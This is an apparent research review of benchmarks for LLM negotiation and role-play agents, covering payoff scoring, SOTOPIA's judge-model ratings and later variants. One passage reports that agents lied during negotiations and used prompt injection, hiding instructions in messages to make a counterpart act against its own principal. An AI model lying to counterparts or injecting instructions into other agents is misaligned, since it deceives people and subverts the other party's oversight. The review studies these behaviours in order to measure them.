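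The supply-chain study supports this within one company's models. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer, against the same GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. But across companies, the more capable model didn't reliably do better. Alibaba's flagship Qwen model was highly capable but kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to other companies' models. Google's Gemini kept 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer. When two flagship models from different companies swapped roles, the split shifted by between 7 and 18 percentage points.

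The models also differed when they negotiated with copies of themselves, where neither side was more capable. The buyer received an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's low share as a seller looks more like a habit tied to the role than generosity, since a generous model would presumably also give up some of the surplus as a buyer, and the Qwen buyers kept most of it.

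Part of that habit comes from how the models talk. When the researchers allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share in GPT-5-mini's self-play rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while results for the stronger Gemini models shifted in favour of sellers. So even a numerical score partly reflects the conversation, whose effect differs between models.

A result against one counterpart therefore can't be assumed to hold against another. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues account for this when analyzing how language models divide privately valued items. They treat each model as a strategy in a larger game and look for equilibria, in which no one would gain by switching to another model. This lets them ask which models are worth choosing in a given population, rather than which model is the best bargainer.

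An agent's payoff also depends on its rivals when its counterpart can make a deal with someone else. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) simulated a freight market in which every shipper negotiated a price with every carrier at the same time, with six turns per side. A matching procedure then paired shippers with carriers, with shippers preferring the lowest price they had agreed on and carriers the highest. An agent could therefore agree on a price and still lose the deal to a rival's better offer, and agents left unmatched scored zero.

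The researchers entered nine bargaining programs in a tournament, using methods that included hand-written rules, search, optimisation and learned strategies. One program had learned to bargain by reinforcement learning in isolated negotiations. When carriers were scarce, it beat all eight rivals in the carrier role. When shippers were scarce and carriers had to compete for them, it found a match only 16% of the time, down from 62%. It had learned to get a good price, but its training had never required it to compete for a partner. A second version, which had practised against rivals, found a match more than 91% of the time in every condition but earned less than all eight other programs as a shipper in two of the three conditions. The researchers traced its low earnings to a mismatch between its inputs in training and in the tournament.

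The researchers also tested nine language models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. These lost significantly to the two strongest programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. The results are a poor guide to what leading models could do, because the models tested were fairly small and ran on a single workstation. One model, deepseek-r1:70b, found a match only 2.5% of the time because it kept exceeding the 90-second limit for a reply. Another, llama3.3:70b, earned the highest average profit among the shippers, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The results do show that fluent negotiation is not enough to beat a program that calculates its offers well.

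### Hard bargaining and warmth

The 2017 model lost many of its deals with people because it bargained hard. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* reports almost the opposite for language models that bargain with one another. A team led from Yale paired five models from 2025 in all 25 combinations of buyer and seller and gave every pair the same 600 product listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Only 400 of the listings had a bargaining zone. The agents sent messages with one command and made binding offers with another. In free conversation, a mentioned price may be an offer, a hypothetical or a reference to the market, and a program can't compute payoffs reliably without knowing which.

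As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its reservation value, while the others opened at roughly twice theirs, but it then conceded the fastest. It had the highest figures of any seller for both the share of possible deals closed (95.6%) and the share of the surplus kept from them (77.0%). Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded more slowly, closed the fewest deals (91.7%) and kept 72.6% of the surplus. A high opening price therefore didn't stop these buyers from making a deal when the seller was willing to lower it.

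Buyers did worse with o3 than with any other seller, even though the other measures seem to favour it. The price in a sale only divides the surplus, so a seller that closes more deals also tends to create more joint gain. If failed negotiations count as zero, buyers received about 22% of the available surplus from o3 and about 46% from DeepSeek-V3, although DeepSeek-V3 closed fewer deals. An evaluator who wants to know how good an agent is to deal with should report the counterpart's average score as well as the agent's own.

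The listings with no bargaining zone give another reason to do this, because the firmness that helped o3 close good deals also pushed weaker agents into bad ones. When o3 was the buyer, sellers agreed to deals below their own limits in 5.0% of these cases, while the next-highest figure for any buyer was 0.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted such deals in 9.5% of its cases against o3, and a copy of o3 never did. The buyer almost never broke its own limit.

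An average share can also depend on which goods the evaluator chooses. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash captured 17% of the surplus in the fifth of listings where its limit was lowest and 30% in the fifth where its limit was highest. The more expensive goods left more room between the two limits, so clumsy bargaining reduced its share less. The share for o3 stayed between 44% and 50% throughout. A benchmark with mostly wide bargaining zones would therefore understate the difference between the two models.

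In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues at MIT (2025) held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. They modelled it on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the 1980s, in which experts submitted strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so any systematic differences came from the prompts. Each agent negotiated with every other over the sale of a chair, a lease and a job offer, for about 120,000 negotiations in total. The lease and job negotiations each covered several issues, so the parties could gain by trading concessions.

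The organisers scored the agents on the value they claimed, the total value created, the number of turns they needed and the impression they left on their counterparts. Another model, GPT-4.5, rated how much each prompt emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness, sympathy and understanding of the other side's needs. One of the researchers independently rated a subset of the prompts as a check.

Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals in all the scenarios. In the lease and the job offer, they also earned more points and created more value. In negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and warmth had no significant effect on the total value created. Warmth seems to have helped mainly by preventing breakdowns. Dominant agents claimed more value when they reached a deal. The published version of the study covers more than 180,000 negotiations.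 MIT Sloan's article on it, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, likewise reports that aggressive agents sometimes won strong terms but were more likely to end in an impasse.

Warm agents may have scored lower per deal because they also closed deals with difficult counterparts, not necessarily because they gave more away. Suppose a cold agent closes only deals with easy counterparts, worth 7 points each, and a warm agent closes those same deals plus some with difficult counterparts, worth 4 points each. The warm agent's average will be lower, even though it did as well as the cold agent wherever both succeeded. Any score that covers only completed deals has this problem, including the 8.0 points per deal of the hard-bargaining model from 2017.

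It is also unclear how much of the effect came from warmth itself. The participants chose their own prompts, so those who asked for warmth may have written better instructions in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues' statistical model included only warmth and dominance. An experiment that added warmth to half of a set of identical prompts would be more convincing.

The MIT and Yale results seem to conflict because the MIT team rated the manner that a prompt asked for, while the Yale team measured opening prices and the pace of concessions. An agent can be friendly in its messages and demanding in its offers. The Yale comparison also rests on only five models, which differ in much more than how hard they bargain. Neither study supports the view that an agent must choose between being pleasant and doing well. The teams also don't treat warmth as evidence that an agent cares about its counterpart,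 and a selfish agent that wanted more deals would have reason to be warm.

### What computed payoffs leave out

The most obvious omission from payoff scores is honesty, because an agent earns the same points from a deal whether or not it lied to get it. Zhu and colleagues therefore examined the transcripts of their business-school negotiations as well as the payoffs. They report lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while models from xAI had rates in the single digits or low double digits.

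Besides lying, agents can use prompt injection, hiding instructions in their messages in the hope that the counterpart will obey them as if they came from its own principal. According to MIT Sloan, this tactic could be highly effective in the negotiation competition. If a seller gives up its whole surplus this way, both parties' scores are the same as if it had made a very generous concession.

Computed payoffs also usually cover only a single episode. In most of these designs the two agents never meet again, so an agent loses nothing by leaving its counterpart angry. The MIT competition partly addressed this by asking counterparts how they felt about the negotiation. Most of those counterparts were language models, and it is not obvious what their answers mean. But Vaccaro and colleagues also had 259 people negotiate with the agents, and found a moderate correlation of 0.54 between people's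 ratings and those given by agents. The questionnaire therefore seems to measure something that people notice too, although it doesn't show whether they would negotiate with the same agent again.

In E-Commerce Bench, agents can buy from the same supplier repeatedly throughout the year. The models reordered an item from an honest supplier that had already sold it to them 8,647 times in total, but only two of the 18 showed any clear sign of pushing the price down. Fan and colleagues interpret this as a failure to learn from experience, which is reasonable in a benchmark that scores only the shop's assets. With a human supplier, though, a buyer might produce the same price record by choosing not to press for a lower price, in order to preserve goodwill.

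Finally, the assigned payoffs may not match what the parties want. The people who walked away from the 2017 model chose zero points over a deal that would have given them some. This was a mistake by the task's scoring, but they may have cared about not giving in to a stubborn partner, or cared little about the points. Lewis and colleagues paid the workers who produced their dataset 15 cents per dialogue, with a 5-cent bonus only for a maximal score. If the people in the later tests worked on the same terms, refusing a poor deal cost them no money.

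Language-model agents that receive their values in a prompt don't have preferences of this kind, but their principals do. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees chatted briefly with Claude about their reading tastes and then sent an agent to trade books for them. The agents' rankings of the books agreed with their principals' own rankings on 61% of pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about what people wanted. A benchmark that gives each agent a complete and accurate table of values doesn't test how well agents learn their principals' preferences, which was the main problem in this market.

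## Role-play conversations scored by a judge model

Many social goals, such as sharing a friend's blanket or getting a partner to stop texting during a video call, have no obvious point value. To test agents on these goals, researchers have them talk in character and use a judge model to score the conversation. The benchmark in *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) made this design popular, and many later studies reuse its scenarios, its scoring or both.

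### How SOTOPIA stages a conversation

SOTOPIA has 90 scenarios and 40 characters. Each scenario comes with five different pairs of characters, which gives 450 tasks. Each character has an age, an occupation, a personality, moral values, a decision-making style and a secret. The two agents alternate for up to 20 turns, and either may leave early. On its turn, an agent can speak, make a gesture, take a physical action or do nothing. It expresses all of these in text, including physical actions such as a hug.

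What the agents know about each other depends on their relationship. Family members, friends and romantic partners see everything in each other's profiles except secrets. Acquaintances see a name, an occupation, pronouns and some public information, while strangers see nothing. No agent sees the other's goal.

GPT-4 drafted the characters and the scenarios. For 60 of the scenarios, the researchers gave it a short situation from an existing dataset (ten came from *Deal or No Deal?*) and asked for a point that the two sides would disagree on at first and have to resolve together. They made the other 30 by filling templates with data from online classified ads and a task about finding mutual friends. They then checked every scenario by hand, edited where necessary, and threw out 10%.

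This procedure affects what the scores can show about cooperation. A prompt that asks for disagreements people can resolve together will probably produce few in which the right decision is to walk away. Zhou and colleagues describe most of their scenarios as fundamentally cooperative. GPT-4 also played many of the characters and rated the conversations, so its biases about how a disagreement should go may have influenced the scenarios, the conversations and the ratings. The hand-editing reduces this risk for the scenarios but not for the ratings.

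### Seven ratings and their average

After each conversation, the judge rates both agents on seven dimensions. The table gives the average ratings for GPT-4 as an agent, first from GPT-4 as the judge and then from people. The people rated a smaller set of conversations, which left out the weakest of the four models in the study.

| Dimension | Range | What it covers | Rated by GPT-4 | Rated by people |
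|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the agent achieved its private goal | 7.62 | 7.30 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character | 9.28 | 7.63 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned something new and important | 3.73 | 3.11 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether its relationship with the other character improved | 1.94 | 1.86 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost materially | 0.81 | 0.42 |
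| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Whether it gave away what it wanted to hide | −0.14 | −0.27 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke norms or laws | −0.07 | −0.36 |

The overall score is the unweighted average of the seven scores. The judge's ratings of GPT-4 add up to 23.17, so its overall score is 3.31. Believability accounts for 9.28 of those points (40%) and relationship for 1.94 (8%). This alone makes the overall score a poor measure of cooperation, because an agent that plays a ruthless character convincingly earns most of the credit it would get for playing a kind one equally well.

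Each of the seven dimensions describes how one agent did, so none measures joint gain. *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) reports the average of the two agents' scores, which is closer to a joint measure but doesn't distinguish ratings of 10 and 4 from two ratings of 7.

### The antique chair

In one of SOTOPIA's scenarios, a seller is offering an antique chair for $100. The seller's private goal is to sell it for $90, and the buyer's is to buy it for $80. If they settle on $85, neither has fully met their goal, and how much credit each gets is left to the judge model.

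If the two goals are limits, no price is acceptable to both sides. The buyer has paid $5 too much and the seller has accepted $5 too little, so they should have parted without a deal. If the goals are only hopes, both sides may be happy with the price. For example, if the seller would have taken $60 and the buyer would have paid $100, any price between those two figures would have created a surplus of $40. The scenario doesn't include either side's reservation value, so an evaluator can't tell whether there is a surplus or compute its size.

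The judge's instructions don't specify a score for a price of $85. They define 0 as minimal achievement of the goal and 10 as complete achievement, with higher numbers for more progress. A strict judge that reads the goals as limits could give each side 0. Another might lower the rating evenly across the $10 gap and give each side 5. A lenient one might decide that both mostly succeeded and give each 7. The pair's total for the same conversation could therefore be 0, 10 or 14.

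The lenient judge also makes a compromise look like a joint gain. If that judge gives the buyer 10 and the seller 2 for a sale at $80, the total is 12, compared with 14 at $85. But raising the price from $80 to $85 only transfers $5 from the buyer to the seller.

SOTOPIA's template for price negotiations is a little more precise, giving each side a target price, a penalty for a price significantly worse than the target, and a bonus for a better one. In one such scenario, a seller lists a phone at $650 with a target of $610, and the buyer's target is $454. If they agreed on the midpoint, $532, each would miss their target by $78. The instructions don't specify whether $78 is significant or how large the penalty is, so the judge also has to decide both.

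### How closely the judge matched people

Zhou and colleagues checked GPT-4's ratings against human ratings of about 200 conversations. They screened 235 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, accepted 43, and had two of them rate each conversation. They then calculated the correlation between GPT-4's ratings and the average human rating, where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

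When models played the characters, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human ratings was 0.71 on goal completion, 0.62 on financial benefits, 0.56 on relationship and only 0.22 on secrets. When people played the characters, the correlation was 0.78 on goal completion, but only 0.34 on financial benefits and 0.27 on believability. Zhou and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could, with some caution, stand in for human raters on some dimensions.

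Goal completion shows the strongest correlation, but ratings can correlate with people's and still be too high or too low. When GPT-4 disagreed with people, it more often gave the higher rating, particularly on secrets and social rules. Its ratings were also further above people's for weak models. For believability, it gave Llama 2 an average of 8.10, where people gave 4.28. On goal completion, GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 1.17 points in the judge's ratings and 2.11 in people's. The two sets of conversations weren't identical, but the difference suggests that the judge understated the gap between the models. It doesn't suggest that GPT-4 favoured its own conversations, since it raised GPT-3.5's score more than its own.

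The correlation of 0.71 may also come largely from easy cases. Some models in the study lost track of who they were playing or failed to answer questions, and almost any judge would notice that those conversations went wrong. Judging whether $85 was a good result for the seller is harder, and a high correlation across all conversations doesn't show that GPT-4 can do it.

Human ratings are an imperfect standard too. When the researchers grouped the ratings into five levels, agreement among the workers was 0.38 on goal completion and 0.16 on relationship, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Workers who read the same conversation often disagreed about whether the characters' relationship had improved, so the ratings were least reliable on the dimension closest to the everyday meaning of cooperation.

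### Whether the score penalises accommodation

To compare GPT-4 with people, the researchers selected the 20 tasks that were hardest for GPT-4 and called them SOTOPIA-hard. People held 40 conversations with GPT-4 and 20 with one another, without knowing who or what their partner was. The judge model gave GPT-4 an average score of 4.85 for goal completion. It gave people an average of 5.95 when they talked to GPT-4 and 6.15 when they talked to each other. Because the tasks were chosen for being hard for GPT-4, the gap is weak evidence of how GPT-4 and people would compare on ordinary tasks.

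Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap partly to how readily GPT-4 gave way. As the buyer of the phone, it sometimes opened by offering exactly $454, its own target, so further bargaining could only raise the price above that target. A person in the same role opened at $400. When two characters had to decide what music to play, GPT-4 tended to suggest that each choose a few songs, while people tended to insist on their own choice.

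Opening at one's target in the phone example is bad bargaining, and a principal would be right to complain. Many people would call taking turns with the music cooperation, and it may well be the best outcome for the pair. Both choices lower the agent's goal-completion score, because that score covers only the agent's own goal.

The relationship score usually won't make up the difference, because the guidance for human raters reserves high ratings for large changes. It treats a rating of 5 for having "reached a mutual agreement" as a mistake and recommends 0 or 1, since 5 is for changes such as strangers becoming best friends. A seller who drops from $90 to $85 could therefore lose several points for goal completion, and perhaps another for financial benefits, while gaining at most one for the relationship. Persistence loses fewer points. In another example from the guidance, a character kept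 haggling after a generous offer, and the recommended penalty for breaking a social rule was minor. The overall score therefore penalises accommodation, unless the judge counts a compromise as achieving the goal.

It is less clear whether people's persistence came at their partners' expense. The judge model gave pairs of a person and GPT-4 an average goal-completion score of 5.40, and pairs of two people 6.15. If persistence only took points from the partner, two persistent people shouldn't have scored higher as a pair. But human raters' averages were much closer, at 5.89 and 6.05. By their ratings, most of the points GPT-4 lost went to its partner. With so few conversations, neither comparison is strong evidence.

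### How the partner changes the score

An agent's score also depends on who it is talking to. In one conversation between GPT-4 and Llama 2, the characters had to find out whether they had a friend in common. Llama 2 repeatedly failed to answer GPT-4's questions. GPT-4 pointed this out and tried to return to the subject, but neither agent achieved its goal. Zhou and colleagues found that weak partners generally lowered other models' scores.

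The choice of partner affects recent models just as much. In *SocialRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) paired GPT-5.5 with four partners on scenarios from SOTOPIA-π, a related dataset. A judge model scored GPT-5.5's goal achievement at 57.0% when its partner was the small model Qwen2.5-7B and at 78.9% when its partner was another copy of GPT-5.5. The untrained Qwen3-8B reached 43.2% with Qwen2.5-7B as its partner. Replacing Qwen3-8B with GPT-5.5 added about 14 percentage points, while replacing GPT-5.5's small partner with a second copy of itself added about 22.

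A partner can raise an agent's score by answering questions and finding solutions that suit both sides, or by simply giving in. These have opposite implications for a test of cooperation. In a payoff-scored negotiation, the evaluator can tell them apart by checking whether the partner's own score went up or down. With judge ratings, this check works only if the judge is equally strict with both agents.

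### The case for open-ended role-play

Despite these problems, Zhou and colleagues have good reasons to use a judge model rather than points and prices. A payoff table can score only the outcomes its designer anticipated. In one scenario, a character on a road trip was supposed to take a turn at driving, and GPT-4 suggested that they pull over and rest instead. In another, two characters discussing how to improve a company's finances decided to keep negotiating with their current supplier while a small group looked for new ones. A table that listed only the obvious options would have had no score for either solution, although finding new options is one of the most useful things a cooperative agent can do.

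People also rarely have just one goal. Someone selling a car to a friend may care about the price, the friendship and their reputation, and may want to hide how badly they need the money. The best approach depends on the other person as well. To persuade a romantic partner to stop texting during a call, an agent might appeal to good manners if the partner values conformity, or to its own feelings if the partner is especially caring. Researchers can vary the characters to test whether an agent adapts in this way, which they can't do with a fixed task of dividing hats and balls.

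Role-play conversations revealed weaknesses that written tests had missed. Llama 2 matched or beat GPT-3.5 on several tests of language understanding but did worse on almost every dimension in SOTOPIA. It had trouble staying in character, moving the conversation forward and responding to its partner. People can play the same roles through the same interface, so researchers can also compare models with people directly.

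The case for using role-play to find failures is convincing, because a reader can see in the transcript when an agent ignores questions or reveals a secret, without having to trust a score. One GPT-4 agent, for example, was supposed to persuade another prisoner to confess but began by revealing its own secret. That case doesn't justify treating an average rating as a measure of how much agents cooperate, because broad and realistic scenarios don't establish what a compromise is worth.

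### Scenarios taken from film scripts

In *AgentSense*, Mou, Liang and colleagues (2024) accepted role-play but criticised how it had been used in earlier benchmarks. Researchers had mostly invented the scenarios themselves, so the scenarios covered a narrow range of familiar situations, such as persuasion and collaboration. Most conversations had two participants with one goal each, whereas real conversations often involve several people with several goals each. Evaluators had concentrated on whether agents achieved their stated goals and neglected how well they kept information private and worked out what others were hiding.

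Their benchmark draws on film and television scripts. GPT-4o divided the scripts into scenes, extracted each character's goals and private information, and removed details that could identify the film. This produced 245 templates. Adding five sets of invented characters to each gave 1,225 scenarios, some with more than two participants. Graduate students checked that the goals in the templates were achievable and clear.

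AgentSense replaces the 0-to-10 rating with a yes-or-no question about each goal, answered by the agent itself, the other participants and outside judge models. The main score is the majority verdict of three judges (GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B). GPT-4o scored highest as an agent, achieving 88.4% of its goals, followed by Qwen2.5-14B with 88.1%. Agents' assessments of themselves were often inaccurate. For example, Llama-2-7B achieved 83% of its goals by its own assessment but 56% by the judges' majority verdict.

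The three judges didn't always agree either. For conversations between copies of Llama-2-13B, GPT-4o judged that the agents had achieved 17% of their goals, Qwen2.5-72B 30%, and Llama-3-70B 72%. Mou and colleagues also saw some bias by the Qwen judge towards Qwen models and by GPT-4o towards itself. A majority vote limits the effect of one judge's errors, but it can't correct an error that two judges share.

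Models did best on goals about relationships and cooperation, and worst on competition and conflict resolution, where they also overrated their own performance the most. GPT-4's results in SOTOPIA fit this pattern. A single average is therefore misleading for mixed-motive scenarios, because a model can get a high average from goals that hardly conflict.

AgentSense may also contain less conflict than the scripts did. Some characters' goals depended on the goals of other characters. The researchers treated this as a flaw and had GPT-4o rewrite those scenarios to reduce the dependence. This makes each goal easier to judge, but in a mixed-motive scenario, what one party can get has to depend on what the other wants.

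The test of private information also has a weakness, because much of GPT-4o's success on it may have come from sensible guessing rather than from what was said in the conversations. Before any conversation had taken place, GPT-4o used the background it received to correctly answer 62% of a sample of 100 multiple-choice questions about what other characters were hiding. After the conversations, it answered 77% of the full set correctly.

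### Scores of recent models

The size of "SOTOPIA-hard" varies between papers. Zhou and colleagues defined it as 20 tasks. *SOTOPIA-Ω* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 70 of the 450 tasks, and *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) also uses 70. *SocialRL* describes it as 14 scenarios, which would come to 70 tasks with five pairs of characters each. The larger set seems to have become standard, so the 2023 human scores of 5.95 and 6.15 are not a reliable benchmark for models later tested on it.

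The scoring has also changed in places. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) uses a financial score of 0 to 10 instead of the original −5 to 5, which raises the highest possible overall score from 5.7 to 6.4.

In *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models from 2024 and 2025 with GPT-4o as the judge. Paired with a copy of itself, GPT-4o scored 8.19 for goal completion on all the tasks and 6.97 on the 70 hard ones. Two models built to reason at length before answering, OpenAI's o1 (5.69) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (5.67), did worse on the hard tasks. Both scored about a point higher when their partner was GPT-4o instead of a copy of themselves.

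The researchers attributed the low scores to poor awareness of social goals and circular reasoning, but stubbornness could produce the same pattern. Two copies of a model that hold out for incompatible goals will both score badly, and each will do better with a more accommodating partner. Zhang, Liu and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4's goal scores hardly rose after the first few turns of self-play, which they explained by a deadlock between agents with conflicting goals. GPT-4o was also the judge, which is a reason to be cautious about its lead, given what Mou and colleagues found.

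Scores from different judges aren't interchangeable. In *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents*, three judge models rated the same conversations. The best of the four methods tested received 5.6 for goal completion from DeepSeek's model, 4.2 from Kimi and 5.3 from GLM. All three judges ranked the four methods in the same order, so the rankings were much more dependable than the absolute scores. A score such as 8 out of 10 means little without the name of the judge.

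A judge model can be consistent and still be wrong. In *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, GPT-5-mini's goal ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.13 over three runs. Repeated runs can't reveal a mistake the judge makes every time, and such mistakes matter more once developers train models on the ratings. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found conversations with perfect goal scores in which an agent mostly repeated itself, or drifted off the subject after two rounds. An agent may reasonably change the subject once it has what it wants, so these scores aren't all errors, but the examples show that we can infer little about the rest of a conversation from a perfect goal score.

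### Checking the judge against outcomes

The best recent evidence about current models comes from scenarios where a program can check what the agents agreed on. Kang, Wang and colleagues adapted social situations from SOTOPIA into one such benchmark, HICO-Bench (*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, 2026). In one scenario, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a client pitch. Leo should present in her place if she can't attend and just review her slides if she can, but only Maya knows whether she can attend. An offer to take over sounds supportive, but it is the wrong plan if she can attend.

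Each of the 180 scenarios has two versions that differ in one private fact, and no plan is right in both. An agent that gives the same helpful answer in both versions must therefore fail one of them. After the conversation, both agents separately record what they agreed, as in *Deal or No Deal?*. A program checks that the records match and that the plan satisfies both sides' private conditions. A judge model then checks that the conversation supports the plan, for example that neither agent claimed authority it didn't have. A conversation that passes both checks is a verified success.

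Kang and colleagues tested 13 models on 240 tasks each and collected SOTOPIA's ratings for the same conversations. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Goal-completion rating | Workable plan | Verified success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.47 | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 9.12 | 62% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.61 | 74% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.63 | 81% | 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.75 | 88% | 81% |
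| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.54 | 87% | 83% |

All 13 models except Qwen3-8B had an average rating between 9.1 and 9.8, while verified success ranged from 50% to 83%. The judge rated GPT-5.6 Luna slightly above Gemini 3.7 Flash, although Gemini succeeded far more often. Of the conversations with a goal rating of 8 or more, 36% failed the checks. On these tasks, the goal rating no longer separates good current models from mediocre ones.

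Some of those failures weren't the judge's fault. GPT-5.6 Luna produced a workable plan in 74% of its tasks, but many of those tasks counted as failures only because the conversation didn't properly support the plan, which a goal rating isn't meant to measure. The partner was always Qwen3-8B, the weakest of the 13 models, so it probably caused some of the mismatched records. A model also performed the second check, although another judge agreed with 90% of its decisions. Still, GPT-4o averaged more than 9 out of 10 for goal completion, even though a program found no workable plan in 38% of its tasks.

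In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) offer some evidence in favour of judge models. Two of them had worked on SOTOPIA, and they now describe judge models as costly, subjective and noisy. They instead use games whose rules decide who wins. Yet when they applied SOTOPIA's ratings to their games, the judge's ratings matched the result in 92.5% of comparisons between two players. The judge had access to how the games ended, so it only had to recognise the result. In Maya and Leo's case, it would have had to detect that a pleasant conversation had led to the wrong result.

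Other studies suggest that judges have particular difficulty assessing the reasoning behind an outcome. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) used ultimatum games, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. The agents were given beliefs such as selflessness, and a judge decided whether their reasoning matched those beliefs. When an agent accepted an offer, the judge often approved simply because the rules allowed it, even where people found the reasoning inconsistent. This seriously limits the use of such judgments to infer an agent's disposition, since a selfish agent and a generous one can accept the same offer.

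The gap between judge models and people depends on the task. In *SocialArena* (2026), individual people matched expert labels on 84% of 152 samples about social intelligence, and every judge model did substantially worse. But *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) had a judge model rate how collaborative conversations were, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with people's ratings, about as high as the agreement among people. That judge looked for specific behaviours, such as misunderstanding or repetition, which are easier to identify than the value of a deal.

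Evaluators can therefore get more from a judge by asking it narrower questions. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025), which links episodes into long chains, adds a yes-or-no checklist to the believability rating for this reason. Where a program can check the facts in a scenario, it is better to use the program, as Kang and colleagues do. But their check doesn't measure joint gain, because any plan that meets both sides' conditions passes. In one of their scenarios, two neighbours must split a $240 fence repair bill. If one of them pays the most he could accept, the agreement scores the same as one that both would have called fair.

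## Experiments that change one feature of the scenario

By rerunning a scenario with one feature changed, researchers can separate some of the possible causes of a generous deal, such as kindness, an instruction or weak bargaining, which a score from a single version can't do. They have varied what the agents know about each other, the personality traits in their prompts, how one side phrases its request, how the models learned to converse and how often the agents have met. Some of the largest effects come from changes that don't affect what either side stands to gain.

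### What each agent knows about the other

Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, varied who could see the private goals in SOTOPIA's scenarios. In one arrangement, two agents played the characters and each saw only its own goal, as in SOTOPIA itself. In another, the agents, which the researchers called mind readers, could also see each other's goals and secrets. In the third, a single model saw everything and wrote the whole conversation as a script.

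The researchers ran 450 simulations in each arrangement with each of two models, and GPT-4 rated goal completion from 0 to 10.

| Model | Two agents, goals hidden | Two agents, goals shared | One model writes both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.95 | 7.45 | 8.44 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7.49 | 8.30 | 8.40 |

For GPT-3.5, sharing the goals closed about a third of the gap between separate agents and scripts, and for Mixtral it closed about nine tenths. Sharing might have closed more of the gap with a better prompt, because each mind reader could see its counterpart's goal but was still told that its own was visible only to itself.

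These averages combine scenarios in which shared knowledge solves the problem with others in which it doesn't. In the mutual-friends task, two strangers at a party each have a list of friends and want to find out whether they know someone in common. Mind readers scored about as well as scripts here, and both scored significantly better than agents with hidden goals. The strangers want the same thing and lack only each other's lists. In one example, each list has five names and Jacob is on both, so anyone who sees the two lists can find him without a conversation. The friend's name therefore came up earlier in scripts, first appearing on average 13% of the way through the conversation, compared with 39% when separate agents talked.

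In haggling over goods from Craigslist, mind readers did significantly worse than scripts. Knowing the other side's target price doesn't make that price any more attractive. In SOTOPIA's phone example, the seller hopes for $610 and the buyer for $454. Two mind readers would learn that their targets are $156 apart, but they would still have to decide who gives way. They might even have more reason to leave, since they would know that no price meets both targets.

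A model that writes both sides of a negotiation has no stake in the price, and it can end the argument by making one character give in. Zhou and colleagues remark that characters scripted this way always reached a deal, though GPT-4 counted deals in 94% of conversations. Separate agents with hidden goals reached a deal in only 30%, because they tended to leave when one looked unlikely.

The 94% is not evidence of cooperation, since neither side had to persuade anyone. The 30% isn't clear evidence of failure, because these scenarios specify targets but no reservation values, and some of the agents that left may have been right to do so. Besides the difference in information, one model wrote all the turns of each script at once, and its prompt didn't tell it to try its best for either character, as the agents' prompts did. The comparison between hidden and shared goals is therefore the better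 test of how information affects the outcome.

Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripted conversations and had it play single characters again, with goals hidden. It reached Craigslist deals 93% of the time, up from 30%, but barely improved at finding mutual friends. It had learned to agree as readily as the scripted characters, which is enough to close a sale. It had also learned to suggest a friend's name early on, but it was guessing, because it couldn't see the other character's list. In one conversation it tried Chris and then Demetrius, neither of whom the other character knew.

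A high agreement rate from a simulation therefore means little unless the researchers report what each agent could see, and many don't. Zhou and colleagues had to read the code of *Generative Agents*, a well-known simulation of a small community, to find out how it had produced its conversations. They found that an early version had scripted both sides of the conversations.

Models newer than GPT-3.5 and Mixtral also have trouble using the information they have. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents their counterpart's preferences in negotiations over several attributes, where this should help both sides find good trades. The agents modelled these preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but the informed side didn't reliably get a better result. The agents often offered what they thought the other side valued without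 asking for what they valued most themselves, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. When the researchers required agents to state what they wanted in return for each concession, individual turns looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient.

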